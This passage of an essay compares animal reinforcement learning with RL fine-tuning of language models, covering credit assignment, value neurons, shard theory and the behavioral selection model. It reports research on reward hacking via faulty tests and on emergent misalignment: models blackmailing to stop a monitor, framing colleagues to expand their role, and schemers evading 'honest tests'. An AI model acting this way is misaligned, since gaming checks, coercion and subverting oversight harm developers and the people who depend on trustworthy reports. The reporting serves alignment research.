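GRPO gives more weight to rare successes. If a share p of the attempts at a problem succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 when 10% succeed and 9.9 when 1% do. When successes are ten times rarer, the model therefore learns about 3.3 times as much from each one. But there are ten times fewer of them, so their combined influence falls to about a third, whereas in the mice total learning per hour hardly changed. The weighting also depends on other attempts at the same problem and not on how much time passes.

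Animals also have many innate sources of reward and punishment, such as food, water, pain and nausea. They can learn different things from each, as Garcia and Koelling's rats did from illness and shocks. Several neuromodulators carry such information, and Mei and colleagues stress that they interact, with more than one contributing to the same task. When training a language model, a developer may score a response for correctness, format and politeness, but typically adds the scores together before the update. A correct but rude response can then get the same total as a polite but wrong one, and the total doesn't show which quality produced it.

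### Hindsight credit and reactivation

Illness after a meal mainly reactivates the neurons that responded to a new flavour. Standard training of a language model also runs the past attempt through the network again, but it doesn't use the outcome to select particular parts of that attempt, as hindsight methods do.

HCAPO, a method from Tan and colleagues, is for agents that take many steps. After a successful attempt, the training software adds the outcome to the model's prompt and calculates the probability the model now gives each past action. It divides each probability by the average for the attempt. If the probabilities of three actions are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the ratios are 0.67, 2 and 0.33, so the second action looks most important. The software multiplies the reward by these ratios, normalises the results and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful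 attempts, it ignores negative hindsight signals in case they are wrong.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on a simulated shopping site and from 77.6% to 91.4% on household tasks described in text. Spreading credit across neighbouring steps raised the success rate on the household tasks further, to 96.9%.

*GraphHCA* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show what an exact hindsight ratio would measure:

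P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success after the action) / P(success before it)

If an action raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%, the hindsight ratio is 3. An accurate critic would give the same action an error of 0.5, the difference between the two probabilities, so both methods use the same information. *GraphHCA* estimates the probabilities directly. This avoids the extra pass through the model that gave HCAPO the longest credit-assignment time in *GraphHCA*'s comparison, about 10 seconds.

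HCAPO only approximates the exact ratio, because it compares an action's probability in hindsight with the average for the attempt, rather than with the action's probability before the outcome was known. Suppose an agent opens a cupboard door to get a cup. This step is almost certain with or without hindsight, so its exact ratio is about 1. But if it is far more predictable than the average step, HCAPO gives it extra credit. Zhang classes such probability ratios as proxies for credit unless someone has checked them against what happens when the agent acts differently.

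Hindsight methods serve the same purpose as reactivation but work more like human reasoning about causes. HCAPO relies on the model's judgment of which actions fit a successful outcome, so a false belief could give credit to the wrong action, as it can in people. Connections in the amygdala may change during the reactivation itself, whereas HCAPO's second pass only produces a number. The software uses that number to make the action more or less likely in its original context, where the model did not yet know the outcome.

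### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons inside models

Although developers discard the critic, a language model may contain its own estimate of how well it is doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in several open models. They treated each coordinate of a layer's activity as a neuron and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these neurons whether the model would answer correctly. When they removed the probe's least important inputs, less than 1% of a layer's neurons were enough to predict success about as well as the whole layer. They call these value neurons.

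The probes' predictions were only modestly accurate before the model began its answer. They averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 when the models stated their confidence in words. By the end of an answer, the probes mostly scored above 0.8.

To see whether the neurons mattered, the researchers set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and gave a 7-billion-parameter model 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for four layers:

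| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

Silencing value neurons in one layer also cut accuracy on easier mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, while performance on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points. This suggests the neurons matter particularly for reasoning, but the researchers ran the recall tests only for the layer where silencing value neurons had lowered mathematics accuracy the least. Silencing them in another layer had reduced accuracy to 1.2%, which could mean that the model lost its estimate of success or that its reasoning broke down for some other reason. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They acknowledge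 that a probe trained on different attempts might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply be unusually active.

They also looked for what they call dopamine neurons, which track changes in the chance of success. They estimated the chance at the end of each paragraph by having the model complete the answer several times from there, and kept only paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.3. In some examples, a neuron's activity peaked at a key insight and dipped at a mistake. The overall correlation was weak, averaging 0.28 across layers in one model. Using the signal to choose between four possible next paragraphs still gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

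RL fine-tuning probably did not create the value neurons. When Xu and colleagues compared a pretrained model with a version fine-tuned by RL, 28% of the value neurons found in either model were found in both, against about 0.5% expected by chance. *Do bots feel bad?*, by the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026), describes a related study in which Han and colleagues used RL to train a small model to find rewarded tiles in a text maze. They found a direction in the model's activity that separated good endings from bad ones and also tracked right and wrong answers to unrelated questions. Pushing activity along this direction had similar effects in models that had never been trained on the maze. In both studies, RL seems to have used an estimate that was largely there already.

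### Why a predictor of success need not be a motive

Xu and colleagues say they use the names "value neuron" and "dopamine neuron" only as an analogy for what the neurons compute, although the names suggest that these neurons make the model want to succeed. In an animal, dopamine changes synapses and can make a cue attractive, but a model's dopamine neurons do not supply the signal that changes its weights, because the training software uses its own score. According to Williams, this external score can change the weights directly, even if the model does not represent reward.

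An estimate of success could still influence what a model does. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied this in Qwen3-8B, using conversations in which the task was to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from scores of +1 and −1. They extracted a direction in the model's activity that separated text after the rule had been satisfied from text before. When they pushed activity up along this direction, the model reported more confidence in its mathematics and backtracked less. Pushing it down made the model express self-doubt and try other approaches.

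Jiang and colleagues also trained models to pick a particular word from a list. After training, that word had the highest value of the options 36% of the time, up from 21%. If the value made a word attractive, raising it for another word in the list should have made the model choose that word more often, but it did not. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its current course, not how desirable an option is.

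Williams compares this kind of estimate to that of a chess player who follows the state of the game without feeling much about it. Similarly, the goal-tracking rats described earlier learned that a lever predicted food without becoming drawn to the lever. To show that an internal estimate acts as a motive, researchers would need to change the estimate for one option and see the model's choices change with it.

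Some experiments have come closer to this. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks which of two tasks a model prefers, and that pushing activity along it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise avoid. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered a model's activity during visits to different zones, using a direction built from first-person passages. The model's choices tended to follow the pleasantness or unpleasantness attached to each zone, largely regardless of who was visiting during the steering. So an internal state can guide a model's choices, but this one did not clearly represent what was good or bad for the model itself.

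## Arguments from reinforcement to values

Several writers on AI have argued that reward shapes what a trained model values in much the same way as it shapes what people value. Their theories differ, but most rely on some version of four premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that were active beforehand and received credit.
2. The credit rule determines which computations those are.
3. Computations that grow stronger across many situations act as values.
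4. RL fine-tuning works in the same way.

If all four premises are true, someone who knows a model's credit rule, rewards and initial habits should be able to predict something about its values. The first two premises have good support in both animals and models. The step from strengthened computations to values is less well supported, and RL fine-tuning is only one of the things that shape a language model.

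### What reward strengthens

The experiments on mice and monkeys support the first two premises, and in language models both follow from the policy-gradient formula. Both premises need some qualification, though, because backpropagation, unlike a broadcast dopamine signal, credits only the computations that affected the output. Also, in mice, repeating an action can strengthen it independently of any reward.

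Alex Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but revised this in November 2022 because reward can do more than strengthen what already exists. In the revised version, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Existing computations still matter because Turner expects training to extend them more easily than it builds new ones. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

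### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Turner proposed that human values are shards, their term for influences that past rewards have left on a person's decisions and that particular contexts activate. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit goes to the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations.

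Pope and Turner's shard theory assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex is mostly random at first, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will experience next, and that simple inborn circuits supply reward. Suppose a hungry baby happens to sip apple juice. The sugar brings reward, which strengthens a reflex to reach for any juice pouch in view. Once the baby understands that there can be juice behind its back, reward can also strengthen turning round to get the pouch. Later still, the baby can plan how to get juice. Pope and Turner call this collection of habits a juice shard. They describe shards as "bidding" for plans, but think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

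Their definition of a value is broad enough to include a fondness for doughnuts, and even a reflex triggered by a single sight, whereas people usually mean something that guides a person in many situations. In the juice story, the habit becomes broader as the baby learns more about the world. A language model has already learned a great deal about the world when RL fine-tuning begins. If the story is right, reward could strengthen the model's responses to abstract ideas from the start, without first building up simple reflexes.

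Pope and Turner use the theory to explain why people who would rescue a drowning child in front of them give less to children far away. Most rewards for helping come from face-to-face encounters, so seeing a child activates the habit more strongly than knowing about one far away. Similarly, people avoid the sweets aisle because seeing sweets would activate a craving. To show that the theory cannot explain just anything, they invent a claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and find no history of reward that would produce this effect. But they knew in advance that the claim was false, so this is a weak test. They also acknowledge that a pigeon experiment seems to contradict their explanation of why people persist with failing projects.

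The theory assumes that the brain's credit rule is crude at first. *Shard Theory*, an overview by David Udell, suggests that after a reward, the brain might strengthen every computation from the last 30 seconds that was not already running just before that period. These would include random jitters, but most would not keep gaining strength because they do not reliably lead to reward. At worst, they would survive as tics. The 30-second figure is only an illustration, and it is far longer than the window of about two seconds measured in the striatum. The predicted course of learning does resemble that of Tang's mice, whose behaviour broadened early and narrowed later.

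Pope and Turner suspect that people progress from crude ways of assigning credit to smarter ones. Udell admits that shard theory does not explain this well, because the inborn reward circuits should have no access to an adult's better understanding. In the "ghost" experiment, people's inferences affected even the simple learning that repeats whatever was rewarded. This is part of the answer, but the experiment does not establish how inferences have this effect.

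Critics have also questioned the role the theory gives to genes. Pope and Turner argue that genes cannot directly build in a fear of death, because the neurons that come to represent death are not in a predictable place. Yet twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replies that genes can affect how brain regions learn, which would also explain why mathematical ability is heritable. This is reasonable, but it means two people with the same history of rewards could form different values. Genes can also favour particular associations, as they seem to in rats, which link illness to a taste but not to a light or noise.

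A more serious objection is that people get most of their values from language and culture. On this view, people learn what loyalty or fairness means largely through words, in societies that needed such ideas to hold large groups together. Inborn drives only anchor these ideas. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves out imitation and cultural learning. Turner has speculated that culture may introduce a response such as romantic jealousy, which reward then strengthens. If so, a person's rewards can explain why one idea took hold and another did not, but not where either came from. Pretraining would play a role similar to culture's for a language model, which learns from a great deal of writing about loyalty and jealousy before it receives any reward.

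Udell thought that shard theory would probably not work out as a research programme, though in Udell's view its competitors had little support either.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that RL does not generally produce such agents, because reward changes the learner but need not be what the learner wants. De Font-Reaulx draws the same distinction for people.

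Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovered what the button does and pressed it, the reward would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would collect less rubbish in future. A robot that already aims to collect rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. The argument depends on the robot having acquired that aim, and enough foresight, before it first presses the button. Turner advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until it has both.

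One counterargument rests on proofs that certain RL algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs do not hold in the real world. If they did, a person would cross the world to take cocaine whenever the drug was rewarding enough, whether or not they had ever wanted it. The proofs also require an agent to try every action at least once, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

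Turner disputes another argument, that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

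In 2022 Turner also doubted that an agent early in training would think about reward. An agent putting away rubbish in a blue room had no more reason to think "this will lead to reward" than "this will lead to the wall being blue". By 2025 Turner had realised that pretraining weakens this argument, because a language model can have thoughts about reward from the beginning, and RL fine-tuning may well reinforce them.

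Training changes a feature's frequency with an average push of p(1 − p) times the gap in reward between attempts with and without the feature, where p is the share of attempts that have it. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time when it reasons about how the grader will score it, and 50% of the time otherwise. If 1% of its attempts contain such reasoning, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002. If pretraining has raised the share to 20%, the push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 16 times as large. If thinking about the grader does not change the score, the average push is zero in both cases. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on how often a model thinks about its score and how much this helps, both of which researchers can measure.

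Varied training might also favour reward as a goal. Turner acknowledges that thinking about reward could help an agent both solve mazes and write sonnets, so training on either task would strengthen that kind of thinking, while only mazes would strengthen a trick for solving mazes. If values form from the computations that are strengthened across many situations, this counts against Turner's conclusion.

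Some critics object that Turner's argument applies only to simple learners, and that people, who plan ahead, do pursue reward. Turner replies that whether an agent pursues reward depends on how much it decides by searching for the plan with the highest explicit reward. A program that decides only by this search pursues reward by design, but one that relies mostly on learned habits and estimates may not. RL fine-tuning uses policy-gradient methods, which don't include such a search, though a language model could still write out a plan for getting a high score.

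Turner accepts that people care about how things feel, and thinks that unless they were really hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without any pleasure.

### Desire as the judgement of a critic

According to shard theory, values lie in learned decision-making habits. Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd give a larger role to a critic in the brain that judges each thought as it occurs.

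Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. The warmth is 30 seconds away, so something has to keep the person climbing the stairs. In Byrnes's model, a learned predictor rates the thought as good, and the brainstem goes by this rating because no other evidence is available yet. When the sweater is on, inborn circuits respond to the warmth, and the predictor learns from any difference between this response and its rating. The idea of getting the sweater stays in mind throughout, so the predictor can attach the good rating to that idea after as little as one experience, without passing credit back one moment at a time as simple temporal-difference learning does.

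Byrnes calls the rating valence, and *Valence & Normativity* applies the idea to things as well as plans. On his account, when someone likes the moon, their brain has just learned to rate a thought more highly if the moon is part of it, though to them the appeal seems to belong to the moon itself.

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd extends the idea to abstractions, suggesting that in someone who values freedom, the concept can trigger dopamine. But people could then reward themselves by daydreaming. Herd thinks the critic could learn to distinguish imagining freedom from planning something likely to bring it about, much as rodents learn that one light cancels the reward another light predicts. As evidence that dopamine can respond to abstractions, Herd cites an experiment in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of information about an upcoming drink, even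 though the information could not change what they got. That response is more abstract than a response to the drink, but still very far from a response to freedom.

Philosophers disagree about what valence is. In *On Valence* (2023), Peter Carruthers argues that it is a representation of how good or bad something is for the creature, rather than a command such as "more of this!" Of the two, only a representation can be mistaken in the way a critic's estimate can.

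A language model normally produces text without a critic, so it matters where human desire is located. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out that policy-gradient methods need an estimate of value to learn but not to act. GRPO's group average, for example, is used in training but not when the model answers a user. People's desires may depend mainly on a critic that is active while they decide. If so, a deployed model lacks that component. Any values it has must be in the network that chooses the tokens, which is closer to what shard theory describes.

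That network might have learned something like its own critic, but the experiments on models' internal estimates of success do not yet give good evidence that these estimates do what valence does in Byrnes's account.

The absence of a critic also rules out a safety measure that Herd proposes. If a critic governed an AI system's choices, developers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then directly raise the value the critic gave to that idea. A model without a critic has no such obvious place to intervene.

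### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen proposed the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting an AI's motivations from the process that selects them. It attributes the AI's decisions to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much removing it would change the AI's choices across many situations. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result. Mallen uses the word only to help predict behaviour and doesn't claim that any part of the network corresponds to a motivation.

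Consider a model that developers train to write code, with a reward that combines the number of tests passed and a score from a reward model. The model's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward affects which patterns have influence once the developers release the model, and those patterns then affect the world. Mallen describes three types of motivation that could all earn the highest possible reward:

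| Type | What it aims at | Why it scores well in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or having influence after release | A high score is the goal or leads directly to it | Probably continues to do what training would reward |
| Schemer | Something that influence after release would make possible, often a long-term goal | A high score helps it to keep its influence until release | Tries to gain long-term power |
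| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | The mixture matches what earns reward | Depends on the mixture |

Suppose one of ten tests is faulty, so correct code passes only nine. A model that does what its developers intended scores 9. A fitness-seeker writes code that also passes the faulty test because it wants the extra point. A schemer does the same because it could lose influence if it scored low, and so does a kludge that includes a habit of passing every test. All three score 10, so the reward favours each of them over the intended motivation but doesn't distinguish among the three.

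Mallen compares selection to Bayesian inference, in which the result depends on what was likely beforehand as well as on the new evidence. Suppose the odds of a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge are 1 to 1 to 8 before training. If selection favours all three equally, the odds stay the same, and the outcome depends on which motivations pretraining and the network's own tendencies made likely. Mallen also doubts that powerful models will reach the highest possible reward, because training cannot strengthen behaviour that a model never tries. Many current models probably finish training without trying some ways of cheating that would have earned reward.

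Arguments about which type is more likely to begin with favor different types. A huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, so there are many more possible schemers than fitness-seekers. Critics object that this count means little unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, since the model has to work out how its score will serve a distant goal. A kludge needs the least reasoning, but it may lack a habit that fits an unfamiliar task. A general aim of scoring well would be useful there, and training would strengthen that aim across many tasks. The kludge is therefore more plausible if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, which a small set of habits could satisfy.

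Developers can distinguish some of these types by changing the incentives. In an "honest test", they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it predicts that the developers will then try to train this tendency away. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because refusing helps it keep its influence, and so does a fitness-seeker that aims at influence after release. If they refused, both would look like well-behaved models. Developers who discard every model that takes the offer will therefore remove reward-seekers but may leave schemers.

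The order of events in training could also matter more than the behavioral selection model allows. Suppose a model tries a crude way of cheating early on, gets caught a few times and stops. It may then never discover a subtler method that would have raised its score. Anyone predicting its behaviour only from what earns the most reward would expect it to cheat, but its training history has made it honest. Turner's view that reward gradually builds habits into a model gives more weight to this kind of history. Mallen finds such effects somewhat plausible and accepts that, if they are common, the behavioral selection model would not help much to predict motives.

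Training can also change behaviour by changing what a model believes. A model that loses a point for failing the faulty test may come to want the point itself, or it may still want to please its developers but conclude that they want it to pass every test, faulty or not. The two models would behave alike until the developers explained what they really wanted. An increase in passing faulty tests therefore doesn't alone show whether a model's values have changed.

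### Reflection and training on text

People can also change or protect their values by thinking about them. Udell describes someone who turns down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there. In shard theory, the person's other values steer them away from rewards that would strengthen the selfish one. Udell similarly explains moral philosophy as a search for a single rule that satisfies each of a person's values in the situations where that value formed. Such a rule can also apply to situations where none of those values ever led to a reward. Reinforcement may have produced the values a person starts with, but knowing what was reinforced would not be enough to predict the rule they settle on.

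Mallen has since written that reflection may be the main source of AI motives, and that the behavioral selection model mostly leaves reflection out. In current language models, reflection has lasting effects only if it changes the weights or something the model will read later. During RL fine-tuning, a moral conclusion written in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the rest of the text. After release, a conclusion can persist if the model saves it in a memory that other copies can read. Mallen points out that some of these saved notes may spread while others disappear, a process more like cultural evolution than training by reward.

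Developers also shape a model's character with text. Anthropic has trained models on text the models generated and on documents about them, and OpenAI has used deliberative alignment to teach models a written specification of how to behave. When a model learns to predict text that describes it as honest, it may become more likely to be honest even if honesty never earned it a higher score. One reader of Mallen's proposal considered this kind of training the most promising way to shape a model's motives and thought the behavioral selection model did not account for it well.

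Mallen replied that much of this training also uses RL, and that the behavioral selection model is meant to cover other kinds of selection too, including cases in which a model generates its own training text. This is a fair defence, but it weakens the simpler argument from reward to values. Knowing every score a model had received would not be enough to predict its values, because the descriptions of its character in the training texts also matter.

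## What is reinforced along with a rewarded output

The animal experiments suggest three predictions about RL fine-tuning. First, training should strengthen whatever regularly accompanies success, whether or not it helps. Second, rewarding one behaviour should also make similar behaviours more common, at least at first. Third, reward should not be able to strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Experiments on models partly support all three predictions, but each result can also be explained without comparing models to brains. For the second prediction, that alternative explanation fits the evidence better.

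### Habits that accompany success

In mice, movements that came before a reward only by chance were strengthened at first, then lost most of that gain. In a language model, uniform credit should likewise average out a habit that coincides with a few high scores by luck, but it should strengthen one that regularly accompanies high scores, even if the habit doesn't contribute to them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced much of this to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. One of the reward signals in training scored how well a response fitted this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to favour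 responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over responses to the same task without either word.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet its mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Responses that mentioned goblins also ended up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. GPT-5.5 had the habit of mentioning goblins even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

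The scoring system may have given higher scores to the creatures themselves, or to a playful style that tended to include them. Researchers could test which by replacing the goblins with ordinary words, leaving the rest of each response unchanged and scoring it again. In either case, the policy-gradient formula is enough to explain why the habit grew, so the habit is not special evidence that language models resemble brains.

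### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Rewarding an answer can also reinforce the reasoning that came with it. Suppose a model considers cheating, decides against it and solves the problem honestly. Even a perfect scoring system would reward the whole response, and GRPO would give the thoughts about cheating the same credit as the honest solution.

Azarbal and Gillioz (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether such thoughts can do harm. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. One such case gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model had to write code that handled the faulty case separately.

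A system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) told the model to pass the tests, even if this meant special-casing, or get no reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with another model and by hand. This left 146 examples.

They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the examples. If they left the system prompt in place, the model hacked less often afterwards. If they removed it, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although none of the examples contained a hack. It hacked nearly as much as a model fine-tuned entirely on hacks with the system prompt in place. (That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the second model may have learned to hack mainly when told to.)

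The reasoning in the examples is probably the cause. Half of the examples included a mention of the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In one example, the model wrote that it could build in a workaround for the faulty tests but would start with the correct logic.

Another possibility was subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text with no visible connection to it. The researchers expected a purely subliminal effect not to transfer to a different model. But when they fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples, removing the system prompt always led to more hacking than keeping it. Compared with before fine-tuning, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often.

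Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, counts the result in favour of the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. But imitation alone can explain it. Suppose that, without the system prompt, 5% of the model's responses would state an intention to pass the tests, compared with 32% of the examples. If a single logit controls this feature, imitating the examples gives it an average push of

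0.32 × 0.95 − 0.68 × 0.05 = 0.27

This is the difference between the two shares. In ordinary RL, the model trains on each response with the same prompt that produced it, so the shares start out equal, and on average only a difference in scores can change them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning to reason about hacks can lead to hacking, even when every example ends honestly. It doesn't show whether RL would strengthen such reasoning if the reasoning earned no extra reward.

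Another objection, from a reader of the post, is that training favours whatever computation most easily produces the same text, which may not be the one that originally produced it. Fine-tuning on the code without the reasoning would test how much the written thoughts matter. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, and several readers expected the effect to disappear. To test the claim about reward, researchers could run RL without the system prompt, reward only honest solutions, and measure whether thoughts about hacking become more common.

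### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Early in training, the mice in Tang's experiment made more of the movements that resembled the rewarded one. Language models that learn reward hacking can also change in other ways, but these new behaviours resemble the hacking only in meaning.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about several reward hacks, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They then trained the models by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, where the hacks worked. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to subvert oversight. When narrow training leads to broader misbehavior like this, researchers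 call it "emergent misalignment."

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. They measured misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to.

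Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, had less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute. All four of their models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the misconduct that followed varied greatly. These are the rates in some of the worst runs:

| Model | Source of knowledge about hacks | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
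|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |

The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed when it learned of the hacks from its prompt. Some of the increase in Olmo 7B's misconduct may not come from hacking, because its misconduct also rose slightly in the same training with the hacks disabled. Hacking can therefore spread to other misconduct but does not do so reliably, and a model that hacks almost every coding problem may still answer most other questions normally.

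### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

How far misconduct spreads beyond the hack depends on how the prompt describes the hack. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90% when the prompt presented hacking as acceptable during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny tried it by adding lines such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

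Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They tried each instruction in a single run with Olmo 7B, and the highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague occurred with inoculation prompts. The small number of runs and the weak initial effect could explain the difference from the first results, but the technique is evidently less reliable than those results suggested.

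When inoculation works, the model still gets rewarded for the same kind of hack, but other misconduct spreads less. Similarity between actions cannot explain this, because ending a program early is just as similar to framing a colleague whether or not the prompt permits it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining has taught the model to associate cheating with bad character. Rewarding a hack would then strengthen the bad character too, unless the prompt gives an innocent reason for the hack.

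Jose and Stastny tested whether new associations could change what is reinforced along with reward hacking. They fine-tuned a model on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When the model then learned to reward hack through RL, it cited consequences much more often to justify its answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. Judging actions by their consequences does not obviously resemble hard-coding a test result, so here reinforcement spread through an association learned from text.

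An existing association between hacking and misconduct was harder to break. Another 56,000 documents described hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. After training on them, the model praised hacking and defended it when challenged, but after RL it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its misconduct score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct even though they praised hacking. Some of the difference existed before RL, because the documents made the model more willing to disrupt the monitor.

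*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides different evidence for the role of earlier training. It found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

A simpler explanation of inoculation is that an instruction to hack makes hacks likely from the start, and training pushes less on text that the model was already likely to write. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this in supervised fine-tuning. Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In one setting, they trained a model only on code that hard-coded the answers to visible tests. The model hacked less afterwards if the training prompts had asked for such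 code, while unrelated instructions worked much worse.

But a smaller push cannot be the whole explanation. The documents praising hacking also made Jose and Stastny's model learn to hack sooner, yet its misconduct increased. A direct test would compare instructions that bring out hacking equally often but differ in whether they present it as permitted. If the spread still differed, the meaning of the instruction would matter apart from how often it brings out hacking.

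The brain comparison may still describe part of the process. Rewarding one movement in a mouse may reinforce similar movements because they use overlapping neurons, and rewarding one output of a language model may reinforce related ideas because they share internal features. But a language model learns from text which ideas are related, so we cannot use experiments on movement to predict what else rewarding a hack will reinforce.

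### Whether later training narrows the spread

In mice, repetition removed much of the extra strength gained by similar movements, because those movements often occurred without reward. Training on coding problems does not weaken a tendency to frame a colleague in this way, because the model has no opportunity to do so while solving them. In Jose and Stastny's runs with the documents praising hacking, misconduct stayed level once the model was hacking nearly every problem. By then, nearly every attempt got the same score, so GRPO had almost stopped changing the model.

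Supervised fine-tuning can reverse the order seen in mice, with the effect becoming broader as training on a narrow task continues. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models to write insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, consistently became misaligned on unrelated questions. In the runs where this happened, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. One run with DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 of 40, and its answers to other questions then deteriorated sharply.

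Developers can instead follow the narrow training with examples of good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a system prompt required it to write each answer as a Python string, as if it were coding, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

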